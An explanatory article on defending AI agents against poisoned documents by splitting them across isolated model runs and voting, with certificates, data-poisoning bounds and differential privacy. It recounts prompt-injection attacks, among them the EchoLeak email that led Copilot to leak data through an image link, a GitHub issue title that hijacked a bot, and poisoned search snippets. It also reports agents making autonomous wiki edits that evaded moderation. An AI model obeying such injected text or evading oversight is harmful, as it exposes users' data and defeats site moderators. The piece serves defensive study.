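# Limiting the influence of any single document or instance on an AI agent's decision by aggregating isolated runs

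## How one document can take over an agent, and how separate runs could prevent it

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or sending messages, as well as writing text. Most of its work begins with reading emails, web pages, invoices, search results, or the output of other programs. Strangers write much of this material, and one malicious document can change what the agent concludes or does. One family of defences assumes that some documents will be bad and tries to limit the influence of any single one. It divides the documents among separate runs of the model, has each run answer independently, and combines the answers using a rule that limits each run's influence, such as a majority vote.

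### Why one document can be enough

A model works from its context, meaning all the text it receives for one run: the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents, tool results and memory. A common arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches the documents closest in meaning to a question and the program merges them with the question into one prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write the whole operation as a single line:

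r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₙ)

Here i is the instruction, q is the question, p₁ to pₙ are the n documents, and r is the answer. The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end, so the model gets one long string.

Nothing in that string reliably separates instructions from evidence. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into a form field and the database ran them. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the British National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, says that language models have no equivalent protection and may never have a complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

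An attacker can use this in two ways, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls corpus poisoning and prompt injection. In corpus poisoning, a planted document supplies misleading evidence, such as a claim that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. In prompt injection, the document carries instructions meant to replace the user's, such as a hidden line ordering the model to send the user's search history to some address. "Poisoned document" will cover both, since the attacker controls the content in each case. For either attack to work, the search component must pick the document, and the document must then sway the answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

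False evidence and hidden instructions are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, consider an emailed request for a travel refund which adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should probably pay if the claim is true, but if it is false, the same sentence is an attack, even though it contains no command. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed such authority, and ran two of Meta's injection classifiers over them. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test is harsh because Meta trained the classifiers to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions" and these emails contained none, but an attacker can also leave such phrases out.

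An attacker does not need much text. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They added about 13 words to the search snippet of a single page, promoting, for instance, a Mexican restaurant in Austin that does not exist. When the search returned the altered snippet, 38% to 51% of the reports named the promoted item, depending on the system. In a second set-up, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the rates were still 30% to 53%. The tests used three open-source systems and fed them altered search results in a sandbox. They did not include OpenAI's or Google's products, because that would have required planting false information on the live web.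 The results suggest that reading many pages may not stop one bad page from influencing an agent's report.

Filtering did not protect the systems either. Zhang and colleagues tried detectors that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted passages were more fluent than genuine posts, so such a filter would remove the genuine posts instead. Results like this are the main reason to look for a defence that does not depend on recognising the bad document.

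### EchoLeak

The best-documented case from a deployed system involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how researchers at Aim Security made Copilot leak confidential data by sending one email.

The email was worded like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so it passed Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot about a project, Copilot's search pulled the email into the same context as the company's internal files. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to include an image in its reply, with the most sensitive details in its context written into the image's web address. The email also contained a request that Copilot not mention it. Microsoft's filter for removing external links missed a less common way of formatting them, and the chat window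 fetched the image automatically, without the employee clicking anything. A browser rule should have blocked the attacker's site, so the address went through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded the request.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so EchoLeak is only a demonstration, though on a production system.

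Another attack, in February 2026, did real damage. Someone put an injection in the title of an issue, a kind of bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI bot that sorted issues for the programming tool Cline read the title and carried out the instruction. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that this gave the attacker the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed Cline also got a second AI agent they had not asked for, about 4,000 downloads in all. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to that one issue and notes that a security researcher had published the weakness eight days earlier. Agents were still being broken in July, when Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had done so in four different ways within ten days.

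EchoLeak was possible because Copilot read a stranger's email in the same run as the confidential files. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend never placing external emails inline with internal documents and the user's query. The scheme below goes much further and separates every document, or small group of documents, from all the others.

### Partition, isolate, aggregate

Xiang and colleagues call their version isolate-then-aggregate. It has three steps.

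1. **Partition.** Divide the n documents into m groups with no overlap. With w documents to a group, m is n/w, rounded up. Each document lands in exactly one group, so b poisoned documents can reach at most b groups.
2. **Isolate.** Start a fresh run of the model, an instance, for each group. Every instance gets the same instruction and question but only its own documents, and none sees another's input or output. At least m − b instances therefore work from text the attacker did not write.
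3. **Aggregate.** Turn the m answers into one decision by a rule that caps what each instance can contribute.

Suppose one of six retrieved documents is poisoned. An ordinary RAG system processes all six in a single run, so that run is exposed to the poisoned document. A partitioned system that splits the documents into groups of two exposes only one of its three runs.

Yes-or-no decisions can be aggregated by vote. Free text is harder to aggregate because instances can word the same answer differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer and count each keyword only once per instance. Alternatively, they combine the instances' probabilities for each next word, which limits each instance's influence because a probability cannot exceed 1, whatever the attacker writes. Having another model summarise all the answers would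 be simpler, but a hijacked instance can copy an injection into its answer. The summarising model would then read the injection in the same context as the other answers, so a single document could again take over the result.

Isolation also has to cover actions. If each instance could fetch images or send messages by itself, the one that read the EchoLeak email might send information out before any vote took place. It would have less to send, because the internal files would be in other instances' contexts, but the vote would come too late to stop it. The natural design lets instances only return answers and reserves the tools for carrying out the aggregated decision.

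The scheme is also meant to contain a run of the model that goes wrong even when its documents are fine. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 autonomous edits to a small German wiki over three months, evading its moderation. When runs are isolated, a misbehaving instance has only one vote among m and no channel through which to influence the others.

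A poisoned document and a misbehaving instance both reach the aggregation rule as a wrong vote, but they call for different designs. The obvious remedy for an instance that misbehaves on good input is to give several instances the same documents and compare their answers. With a poisoned document, this makes the problem worse, because every extra instance that reads it adds a vote for the attacker. The number of documents an attacker can poison depends on the attacker's reach, while the number of instances that misbehave depends on the model and is not guaranteed to be small.

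### What the attacker may do

A proof that such a system resists attack must specify what the attacker can do. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker controls at most b of the n retrieved documents, can write anything in them, and can place them anywhere in the search ranking. The attacker also knows the defence, its settings, the model's weights, the document collection and the user's question. In the variant they mostly study, the attacker adds b documents, which pushes b legitimate ones off the list.

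This allowance is deliberately generous. Defenders who test a system by attacking it learn only how it handles the attacks they thought of, and Xiang and colleagues point to a long record of defences that fell to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a recent example from email. Fixed attacks on their test assistant worked less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that kept revising its claims about who had authorised what succeeded 96.7% of the time.

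Xiang and colleagues therefore define robustness by the worst case. A defence is τ-robust on a question if M(r′, a) ≥ τ for *every* answer r′ that any permitted attack could produce, where M scores r′ against the reference answer a. For questions with a right answer, M is 1 if r′ is correct and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions on which a score of 1 is provable.

Whether this works then depends on b. For web search, Xiang and colleagues think a small b is realistic because an attacker is unlikely to compromise all the top-ranked sites, and they mostly test one poisoned document in ten. That seems reasonable when an attacker has to break into sites, but less so when anyone can publish for free. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly posed as a San Francisco 49ers player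 on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn while defrauding at least 26 women. Some of them grew suspicious and looked him up, and according to the court papers, search engines and AI sometimes confirmed his story based on his own posts. A system that gave each post its own instance would have given him as many votes as he had posts, so b has to count every document an attacker can influence, directly or indirectly. Grouping documents by author or website before partitioning would help where authorship is known.

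No way of aggregating the runs can guarantee a correct decision unless useful documents outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues sort documents into useful, malicious and harmless but irrelevant ones, and note that the task makes sense only under this condition. Suppose u useful documents support the true answer, "refuse", and an attacker who can write up to b documents uses all b to support "approve", where b is at least as large as u. The same documents could also appear in a second case where "approve" is true, the b documents are honest, and the attacker wrote the other u, which is within the limit. A rule that looks only at the documents must return the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If u is larger than b, the second case would require more poisoned documents than the attacker can write, so this problem does not arise.

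The number of poisoned documents should be compared with the number of useful documents, not with all n. If a search returns ten pages and only two bear on the question, it can tolerate at most one poisoned page. Overcoming this limit requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a signature or a telephone call to the supplier. Xiang and colleagues do not count the model's own background knowledge, arguing that anyone who trusted it would not have searched. They also assume an attacker can fake rankings and timestamps.

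### Twenty supplier reports

An agent might have to approve or refuse a payment based on 20 supplier reports. Payments are a plausible target, since Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. If the agent reads all 20 reports in one context, a single false sentence saying that the finance director has already signed off might decide the outcome. With isolated runs, 20 instances read one report each. If 15 vote to refuse and 5 vote to approve, the agent refuses. The margin, which is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, is 10.

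The five instances that said "approve" may have read forged reports, read honest and favourable ones, or misread their reports. Nobody needs to know which happened. How much weight to give the refusal depends on the answers to three questions.

The vote limits how far a given number of poisoned reports can shift the tally, and the margin determines how many an attacker would need to reverse the decision. But a decision that is hard to reverse can still be wrong. If the 15 honest reports are out of date, the agent will refuse a payment it should have made.

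Isolation also requires 20 runs instead of one, and each instance sees only a twentieth of the evidence. If detecting the fraud requires comparing the delivery dates in one report with the invoice in another, all 20 instances will miss it, while a single run with all the evidence might catch it.

The 20 instances can fail together because they are copies of one model. A trick that works on one of them will probably work on any other that reads it. If the model tends to misjudge a certain kind of invoice, many votes may be wrong at once even with no attacker involved. A 15 to 5 vote is therefore weaker evidence than the same vote from 20 independent readers.

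## What can be proved by counting votes

Even if a 15 to 5 vote is weak evidence, it limits what an attacker can change, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to prove this.

### The margin rule

Suppose each instance reads one document and votes for one answer, and an attacker then rewrites b of the documents. The other instances receive exactly the same text as before, so they cast the same votes. In the worst case, all b affected instances had voted for the winner and now switch to the runner-up. The winner loses b votes and the runner-up gains b, so the margin shrinks by 2b. Any other answer also gains at most b votes, and it started no higher than the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe whenever

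margin > 2b

The vote was 15 to 5 against payment, a margin of 10. An attacker who rewrites four reports can change the vote to 11 to 9, and the agent still refuses. Rewriting five can produce a 10 to 10 tie, and the outcome then depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the agent refuses payment on a tie, the attacker must rewrite six.

If the search always returns n documents and an attacker adds b new ones instead of rewriting existing ones, the new documents can push out the b lowest-ranked. Xiang and colleagues therefore start from the n − b documents that stay on the list whatever the attacker does. The attacker cannot change their votes and can add at most b votes for the runner-up, so the winning answer stays the same if it leads by more than b votes among those documents.

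This condition can be as strict as the one for rewriting, although it looks half as strict, because injected documents also remove the votes of the documents they push out. If the lowest-ranked supplier reports all favoured refusal, the 15 to 5 vote for refusal again withstands only four injected reports. If the five reports favouring approval ranked lowest, it withstands nine, because nine injected reports push out all five approvals and only four refusals, which leaves refusal ahead 11 to 9. Rewriting is the stronger attack because the attacker can choose which b documents to replace. Xiang and colleagues use the same voting procedure against both attacks, but can certify fewer questions against rewriting.

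The proof does not use probability, so the margin rule holds even though copies of one model do not make independent errors. If all 20 instances share a blind spot and 15 of them wrongly refuse, an attacker who rewrites four reports still cannot change the refusal. Shared errors change the tally the attacker starts from, but not the number of votes that b documents can move.

The proof holds only if the instances are isolated from each other. If the instance reading one report writes a note into a memory that ten other instances read, rewriting that one report could change 11 votes.

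### When documents have to be read together

Larger groups give each instance more evidence but leave fewer instances to vote. For example, twenty reports split into groups of four make five instances. If all five agree, two poisoned reports cannot change the decision, but three in different groups can. A 4 to 1 vote can withstand only one poisoned report, and a 3 to 2 vote can't withstand any.

Grouping also complicates the proof. RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues' system, groups documents that are adjacent in the search ranking. With six documents in pairs, the groups are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Inserting a poisoned document x at the top changes them to (x, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). Only one group contains the poison, but every group has changed, so the old votes can't be used to predict the answers of the unpoisoned groups. The certification procedure has to try every position where the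 attacker could insert documents and keep the worst result.

The reason to accept all this is that some questions cannot be answered from one document. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG assumes each useful document is enough on its own and that the search finds plenty of them. Groups relax the first assumption, at a price that is easy to work out. Let s be the number of documents an instance must read together to answer. Then n documents can supply at most n/s groups that are able to answer, rounded down. Even if all of those groups agree, the margin rule requires

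b < n / (2s)

With 20 reports, a vote among separate groups can tolerate up to nine poisoned reports when one report is enough to answer, two when an answer takes four, and one when it takes six. If an answer takes seven reports, at most two groups can have enough reports to answer, so no division into separate groups can guarantee the result against even one poisoned report.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that any s documents are enough. If the fraud can be detected only by reading two particular reports together, at most one group contains both, and the other instances will outvote the one that reads that group.

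Overlapping groups do not help much. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, consider every possible subset of w documents and require more than half of the subsets to be free of poison:

C(n − b, w) > ½ · C(n, w)

where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w documents from n. Twenty reports have 4,845 subsets of four. Of these, 3,060 avoid two given poisoned reports, but only 2,380 avoid three, which is just under half. The limit is again two, the same as with separate groups. The two reports that reveal the fraud appear together in only 153 subsets, about 3%.

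If no change to a single document can alter a decision, then the decision is the same whatever that document contains, even if it contains the only proof of fraud. This limit follows from the guarantee itself, so no cleverer grouping can avoid it. Vote counting therefore suits questions where the same evidence appears in several sources.

### The same limit in training data

This kind of counting argument appeared earlier in work on data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in a model's training set. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a set of training images into parts, trained a separate classifier on each, and had the classifiers vote on new images.

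Each image was assigned to a part by adding up its pixel values, dividing by the number of parts, and taking the remainder. This depends only on the image itself, so adding or removing one image doesn't move the others, which avoids the shifting problem that RobustRAG has with groups of neighbours. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects only one classifier, and the outcome of the vote stays the same for up to half the margin in changes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Modifying an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different part.

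With m classifiers, the guarantee can never exceed m/2 changes. More parts raise that ceiling, but each classifier then learns from fewer images. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

| Image set | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived by half the test images |
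|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy to learn, so dividing the data more finely made the vote slightly more robust and only slightly less accurate. On the photographs, finer division reduced both robustness and accuracy. The classifiers became so weak that their predictions no longer agreed, and the margins shrank faster than the number of voters grew. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images before any attack.

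Levine and Feizi did much better against an attacker who can change only the labels. Because the images could be trusted, every classifier learned from all of them, and only the labels had to be divided. With the labels split into 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right 89% of the time, and for half of the test images it would stay right even if 392 labels were changed. The same should work for an agent. Every instance can read documents the attacker cannot change, such as the company's own ledger, without giving the attacker any extra votes.

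Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked whether any defence could do fundamentally better than dividing and voting. They conjectured that if the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to classify a given input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/s poisoned examples in a training set of n. The attacker they consider knows how the clean data are generated and can insert and remove examples.

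The argument compares two possible worlds that call for different answers but whose data differ only by a small share δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell which world it is in. But an attacker who changes a share δ of the data can make one world look exactly like the other, and then no learner can tell them apart. As δ gets smaller, the learner needs more clean examples, and the attacker can hide the difference by changing a smaller share of the data.

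Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, there are k kinds of object, each with its own unknown label. A learner needs on the order of k examples before it can expect to have seen the kind it is asked to label, and an attacker can ruin the prediction by changing a share of the data on the order of 1/k. In the second, every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points.

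The general conjecture appears to remain unproved in the later literature. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) treats it as a conjecture with proofs for particular cases. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows which case the learner will face and can change a share η of the training data. If no rule fits the data perfectly, the best achievable extra error is on the order of √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how flexible the available rules are. With n clean examples and no attacker, it is about √(d/n). Poisoning a share η therefore does about as much damage as cutting the training set to 1/η clean examples, which is the inverse relation in the conjecture. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it, because the result is a worst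 case over all possible data and the conjecture concerns each task and each input separately.

If the conjecture holds, dividing and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. The same is true of a refinement in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which uses each example to train several classifiers. Large gains would then have to come from learners that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the classifiers on more varied, automatically altered copies of their images. At similar accuracy, the vote withstood roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs.

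The conjecture does not carry over directly to documents, because it assumes that clean examples are random draws from one source, and search results are not. The bound b < n/(2s) does not need that assumption, and it has the same practical implication. With 20 reports, using a model that can answer from one report instead of four raises the limit from two poisoned reports to nine.

### Counting keywords

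So far the instances have chosen from a fixed list of answers. RobustRAG extends the counting argument to free text by counting either keywords or next-token probabilities. The keyword method has four steps:

1. Each instance answers from its own documents or replies "I don't know". Let a be the number of instances that answer.
2. The program extracts the informative words from each answer, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. It counts each keyword once per instance.
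3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least min(α·a, β).
4. It sorts these keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model together with the question, but without any documents. The reply is the final answer.

The threshold is a share α of the number of answering instances, capped at a fixed value β. For short questions, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so if ten instances answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers. If only a few answer, the threshold falls so that the filter does not discard every keyword.

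To certify a question against b injected documents, the procedure first collects the answers from the n − b documents the attacker cannot push out. The attacker's own instances may answer or abstain, and each one that answers can raise the threshold. The procedure therefore tries every possible number e of malicious answers, from 0 to b. With a now counting only the honest answers, the threshold is μ = min(α·(a + e), β), and each keyword falls into one of three classes:

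- Keywords with at least μ honest mentions always stay, because the attacker can add mentions but cannot remove honest ones.
- Keywords with fewer than μ − e honest mentions never stay, because even e extra mentions leave them short.
- The attacker decides about every keyword in between.

Suppose there are three documents, one of them poisoned, and a word is kept if at least two instances mention it. The two honest instances answer "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", and the attacker wants "Fuji". If we count only single words, "Everest" has two honest mentions and is always kept. "Fuji" has none, so the attacker's single mention is not enough. "Mount" and "highest" have one honest mention each, so the attacker can decide whether each is kept by choosing whether to mention it.

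The attacker could write infinitely many documents, but only four keyword lists can result: "Everest" alone, with "mount", with "highest", or with both. The procedure runs the model on all four and certifies the question if every reply is correct. If an honest answer had mentioned Fuji for comparison, the attacker could also have gotten "Fuji" onto the list.

The number of lists doubles with every keyword the attacker controls. When there are more than 15 such keywords, Xiang and colleagues stop and count the question as a failure.

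The argument also requires the threshold to be larger than the number of malicious answers. If α is 0.2 and there are four honest answers and one malicious one, the threshold is exactly 1, so the attacker can get any word onto the list. A sound certificate has to treat this case as a failure, but the published pseudocode does not explicitly check for it.

### Counting probabilities

Combining keywords works well for short answers but loses much of a longer text. RobustRAG's other method combines the instances' outputs one token at a time. The program excludes instances that are almost certain to reply "I don't know". At each step, it adds up the remaining instances' probabilities for every possible next token. If the largest sum exceeds the second largest by more than a threshold η, it writes the token with the largest sum. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any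 documents.

All the instances then continue from the same partial answer, which they produced together, so they are not completely isolated. The certification procedure accounts for this by following every partial answer the attacker could cause.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so b malicious instances can add at most b to the sum for any token. Let A and B be the two largest sums among the honest instances. For the attacker's token to appear, its sum has to overtake A by more than η, and it starts no higher than B. This gives four cases:

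- If A − B > η + b, the program always writes the top token.
- If |η − b| < A − B ≤ η + b, the attacker can choose between the top token and the one predicted without documents, but cannot bring in any other.
- If 0 < A − B ≤ η − b, the program always writes the token predicted without documents.
- Otherwise, there is no guarantee, and the certified score for the whole question is zero.

With one malicious instance and η = 4, a gap of 6 guarantees the top token, and a gap of 2 guarantees the token predicted without documents. At a gap of 4.5, the attacker can cause either token, so the procedure has to follow both. The possible answers therefore form a tree that splits at every such point. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete answer the attacker could cause, and the certified score is the lowest score among these answers.

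These trees can become very large. Some tests on longer texts had more than 1,000 possible answers, and Xiang and colleagues scored a random 100 of them. The lowest score in that sample is only an estimate of the lowest score overall, because the worst answer may be among those left out.

For short answers they set η to 0, which removes the two middle cases, and every token then needs a gap larger than b. This is the same margin rule as for injected documents, but with fractions of votes instead of whole votes.

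The thresholds used for longer texts were 1 and 4. When the threshold η is at least b, the attacker can never insert a token, except in an exact tie. But a high threshold also means that more of the text comes from the model's memory, so an answer can be completely safe from the documents because it hardly uses them. Memory works for words such as "the" or "born", which follow from the sentence so far, but much less well for a date the model does not know.

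### Guarantees that depend on what the documents contain

Both methods discard information. Later systems try to avoid this by selecting trustworthy documents and letting the model read them together. Unlike the counting proofs, their guarantees depend on assumptions about what the poisoned documents contain.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) are among those who criticise RobustRAG, which three of them helped to develop, for losing information. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, still starts with one answer per document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. It breaks ties in favour of the set with the higher-ranked documents.

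If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, this method finds exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. With an imperfect checker, the theorem applies only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the number of documents is large enough, and the checker rarely finds a contradiction between two honest answers. With 16 honest documents, it can do so at most about 3% of the time. Shen and colleagues' checker scores about 91% on a standard test of such judgements and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These scores give little reason to think the error rate in the theorem is below 3%, although they do not measure it.

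*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs each document through a separate model, measures how it shifts that model's internal state, and discards the documents whose shifts lie far from the majority's. This needs only one run of the main model, and it provably removes all the poisoned documents if they make up fewer than half of the total and each lies some minimum distance from every honest one. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that false documents may not always meet the second condition. They also assume the attacker has no access to the separate model, while RobustRAG assumes an attacker who knows everything.

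*PRA-RAG* needs a majority of clean subsets, as described above. It represents texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the combined embedding that goes to the model. The proof does not connect that distance to the model's answer. "The director approved the payment" and "The director never approved the payment" may have very similar embeddings, even though an agent should treat them very differently.

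### What a certificate leaves open

A RobustRAG certificate applies to one question and one value of b. A certificate for two poisoned documents guarantees nothing if the attacker controls three. The guarantee also depends on how answers are scored. For short questions, Xiang and colleagues count an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. For biographies, another language model scores the answer, so the certificate is a lower limit on the score from that model.

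Certification also requires knowing which documents are clean and which answer is correct, so that the possible answers can be scored. An agent in use knows neither, so it cannot certify each new answer. Certified accuracy therefore describes only how a system performs on test questions.

A plain vote does allow a more modest check during use, because the margin rule works in both directions. If the observed tally has a margin above 2b and at most b documents are poisoned, the clean documents would have produced the same winner. This check requires no clean copies or reference answer. It shows only that the attacker did not change the decision, and the operator still has to choose b.

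All of this assumes that an instance gives the same answer whenever it reads the same text. Xiang and colleagues ensure this by always taking the most probable token. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by sorting the images and fixing the random seed.

Removing randomness simplifies the proofs, but it can help an attacker when the evidence is evenly split. Suppose a learner has to predict a coin toss from the majority of n earlier tosses. If the coin is fair, the gap between heads and tails is typically around √n. An attacker who knows how the next toss will land can usually reverse the majority by changing that many tosses, a tiny share of a large sample, making the prediction wrong nearly every time. Chornomaz and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that every deterministic learner has this weakness when the data are noisy. They proved that a learner that chooses partly at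 random can avoid it, even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance.

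## What noise and stability tests add

The margin rule guarantees the decision only up to a fixed number of poisoned documents. An attacker who rewrites four of the reports behind the 15 to 5 vote cannot change the outcome, but one who rewrites six can always get the payment approved. Adding random noise to the votes makes the probability of approval rise gradually with the number of rewritten reports. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop published results from revealing who is in a database.

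### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Suppose a hospital publishes statistics about its patients and does not want anyone to work out whether a particular person's record was among them. It can add enough randomness that the published figures would have been almost as likely without that record. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, surveys the privacy guarantees of RAG systems and gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one document and any set S of possible outputs,

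Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are, the less the output can depend on any one document. Privacy researchers want this because an output that barely depends on a record reveals little about it. The same inequality also limits an attacker. Let D be the clean documents, D′ the same documents with one of them poisoned, and S the decisions the operator considers bad. If δ is zero, the poisoned document can multiply the probability of a bad decision by at most e^ε, whatever the attacker writes in it.

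For b poisoned documents, we can change the documents one at a time and apply the inequality at each step:

Pr[bad decision, b poisoned] ≤ e^(bε) · Pr[bad decision, none poisoned]

At ε = 0.5, one document can multiply the probability of a given decision by at most 1.65, and four documents by at most 7.4. If an agent with clean documents would approve a fraudulent payment 0.1% of the time, four poisoned documents can raise that to at most 0.74%.

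If δ is positive, each step also adds δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. The right-hand side then gains the term

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((b−1)ε))

With ε = 0.5, δ = one in a million and b = 4, the extra term adds only about 0.00001. It grows very fast when ε is large. Zhang works out the case of ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, settings from a published system. With two documents, the extra term is already about 2.2, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

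The guarantee only limits the factor by which one document can raise the probability of a bad decision, so it helps only if bad decisions are rare to begin with. Even at ε = 0.5, an agent that is wrong 30% of the time on clean documents could be wrong almost half the time after one poisoned document. At ε = 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which rules out very little.

The guarantee also depends on what "differ in one document" means. Some systems' proofs cover adding or removing a document, but an attacker who rewrites one has in effect removed it and added another. Extending these proofs to cover rewriting, using the general conversion, doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. The guarantee also requires that the attacker not see the random numbers before writing the documents. This is a stronger requirement than in Chornomaz and colleagues' result, where the learner's randomness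 helped even if the attacker knew it.

### From subsample-and-aggregate to noisy votes

An operator cannot get this guarantee by adding noise to a single run without making the answer much less accurate. *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses* (Yang and Reiter, 2023) considers a yes-or-no finding, coded as 1 or 0, that one record might reverse. Protecting it at ε = 1 takes noise that exceeds 0.5 in size about 60% of the time, which makes the answer close to useless.

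Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith solved this problem in 2007 with a method called subsample-and-aggregate. The analyst splits the data into disjoint subsets, computes the answer on each, and adds noise only to the combined result. Yang and Reiter use it to count how many subsets give a "yes". Changing one record can change only one subset's answer, so the count moves by at most one and the noise stays the same size as before. But with 100 subsets the count can range from 0 to 100, so the same noise has little effect.

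PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, brought the method to machine learning. They trained separate "teacher" models on disjoint parts of a private dataset, had the teachers vote on the label of each new example, and added noise to the vote counts before choosing the winner. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how later researchers adapted the vote to prompting by giving one model disjoint sets of examples in separate prompts, instead of training many models. This is the same partition, isolate and aggregate scheme, with noise added in the last step.

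In these systems, the noise protects privacy and does not limit an attacker's influence. *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (Ramsay and Spicker, 2025) shows this for decisions that need a number, such as an amount to pay. Its method pulls extreme values in to a range estimated from the data, averages all the values, and adds noise. If an attacker can replace a share η of the values after seeing the rest, the error includes a term on the order of σ√η, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. But a version without noise, which Lugosi and Mendelson published in 2021, already gave the best achievable protection against such an attacker by pulling in the extreme values.

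### The 15 to 5 vote with noise

In the earlier example of 20 supplier reports, 15 votes were to refuse the payment and 5 were to approve it. The program adds an independent random number to each count and announces whichever total is higher. It draws these numbers from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Rewriting one report can lower one count by one and raise the other by one, a total change of two, so the noise needs a scale of 2/ε, which is 4 when ε = 0.5.

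If the correct answer leads by d votes and the noise has scale λ, the probability that the noise reverses the result is

¼ · (2 + d/λ) · e^(−d/λ)

With no attacker, d is 10 and the agent wrongly approves the payment about 9% of the time. If an attacker turns one refusal into an approval, d falls to 8 and the error rate rises to about 13.5%. The plain vote correctly refuses the payment in both cases.

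| Reports rewritten | Refuse–approve | Plain vote approves | Noisy vote approves | Most that ε = 0.5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15–5 | never | 9.2% | |
| 1 | 14–6 | never | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 13–7 | never | 19.5% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 11–9 | never | 37.9% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 10–10 | depends on the tie rule | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 9–11 | always | 62.1% | 95.5% |
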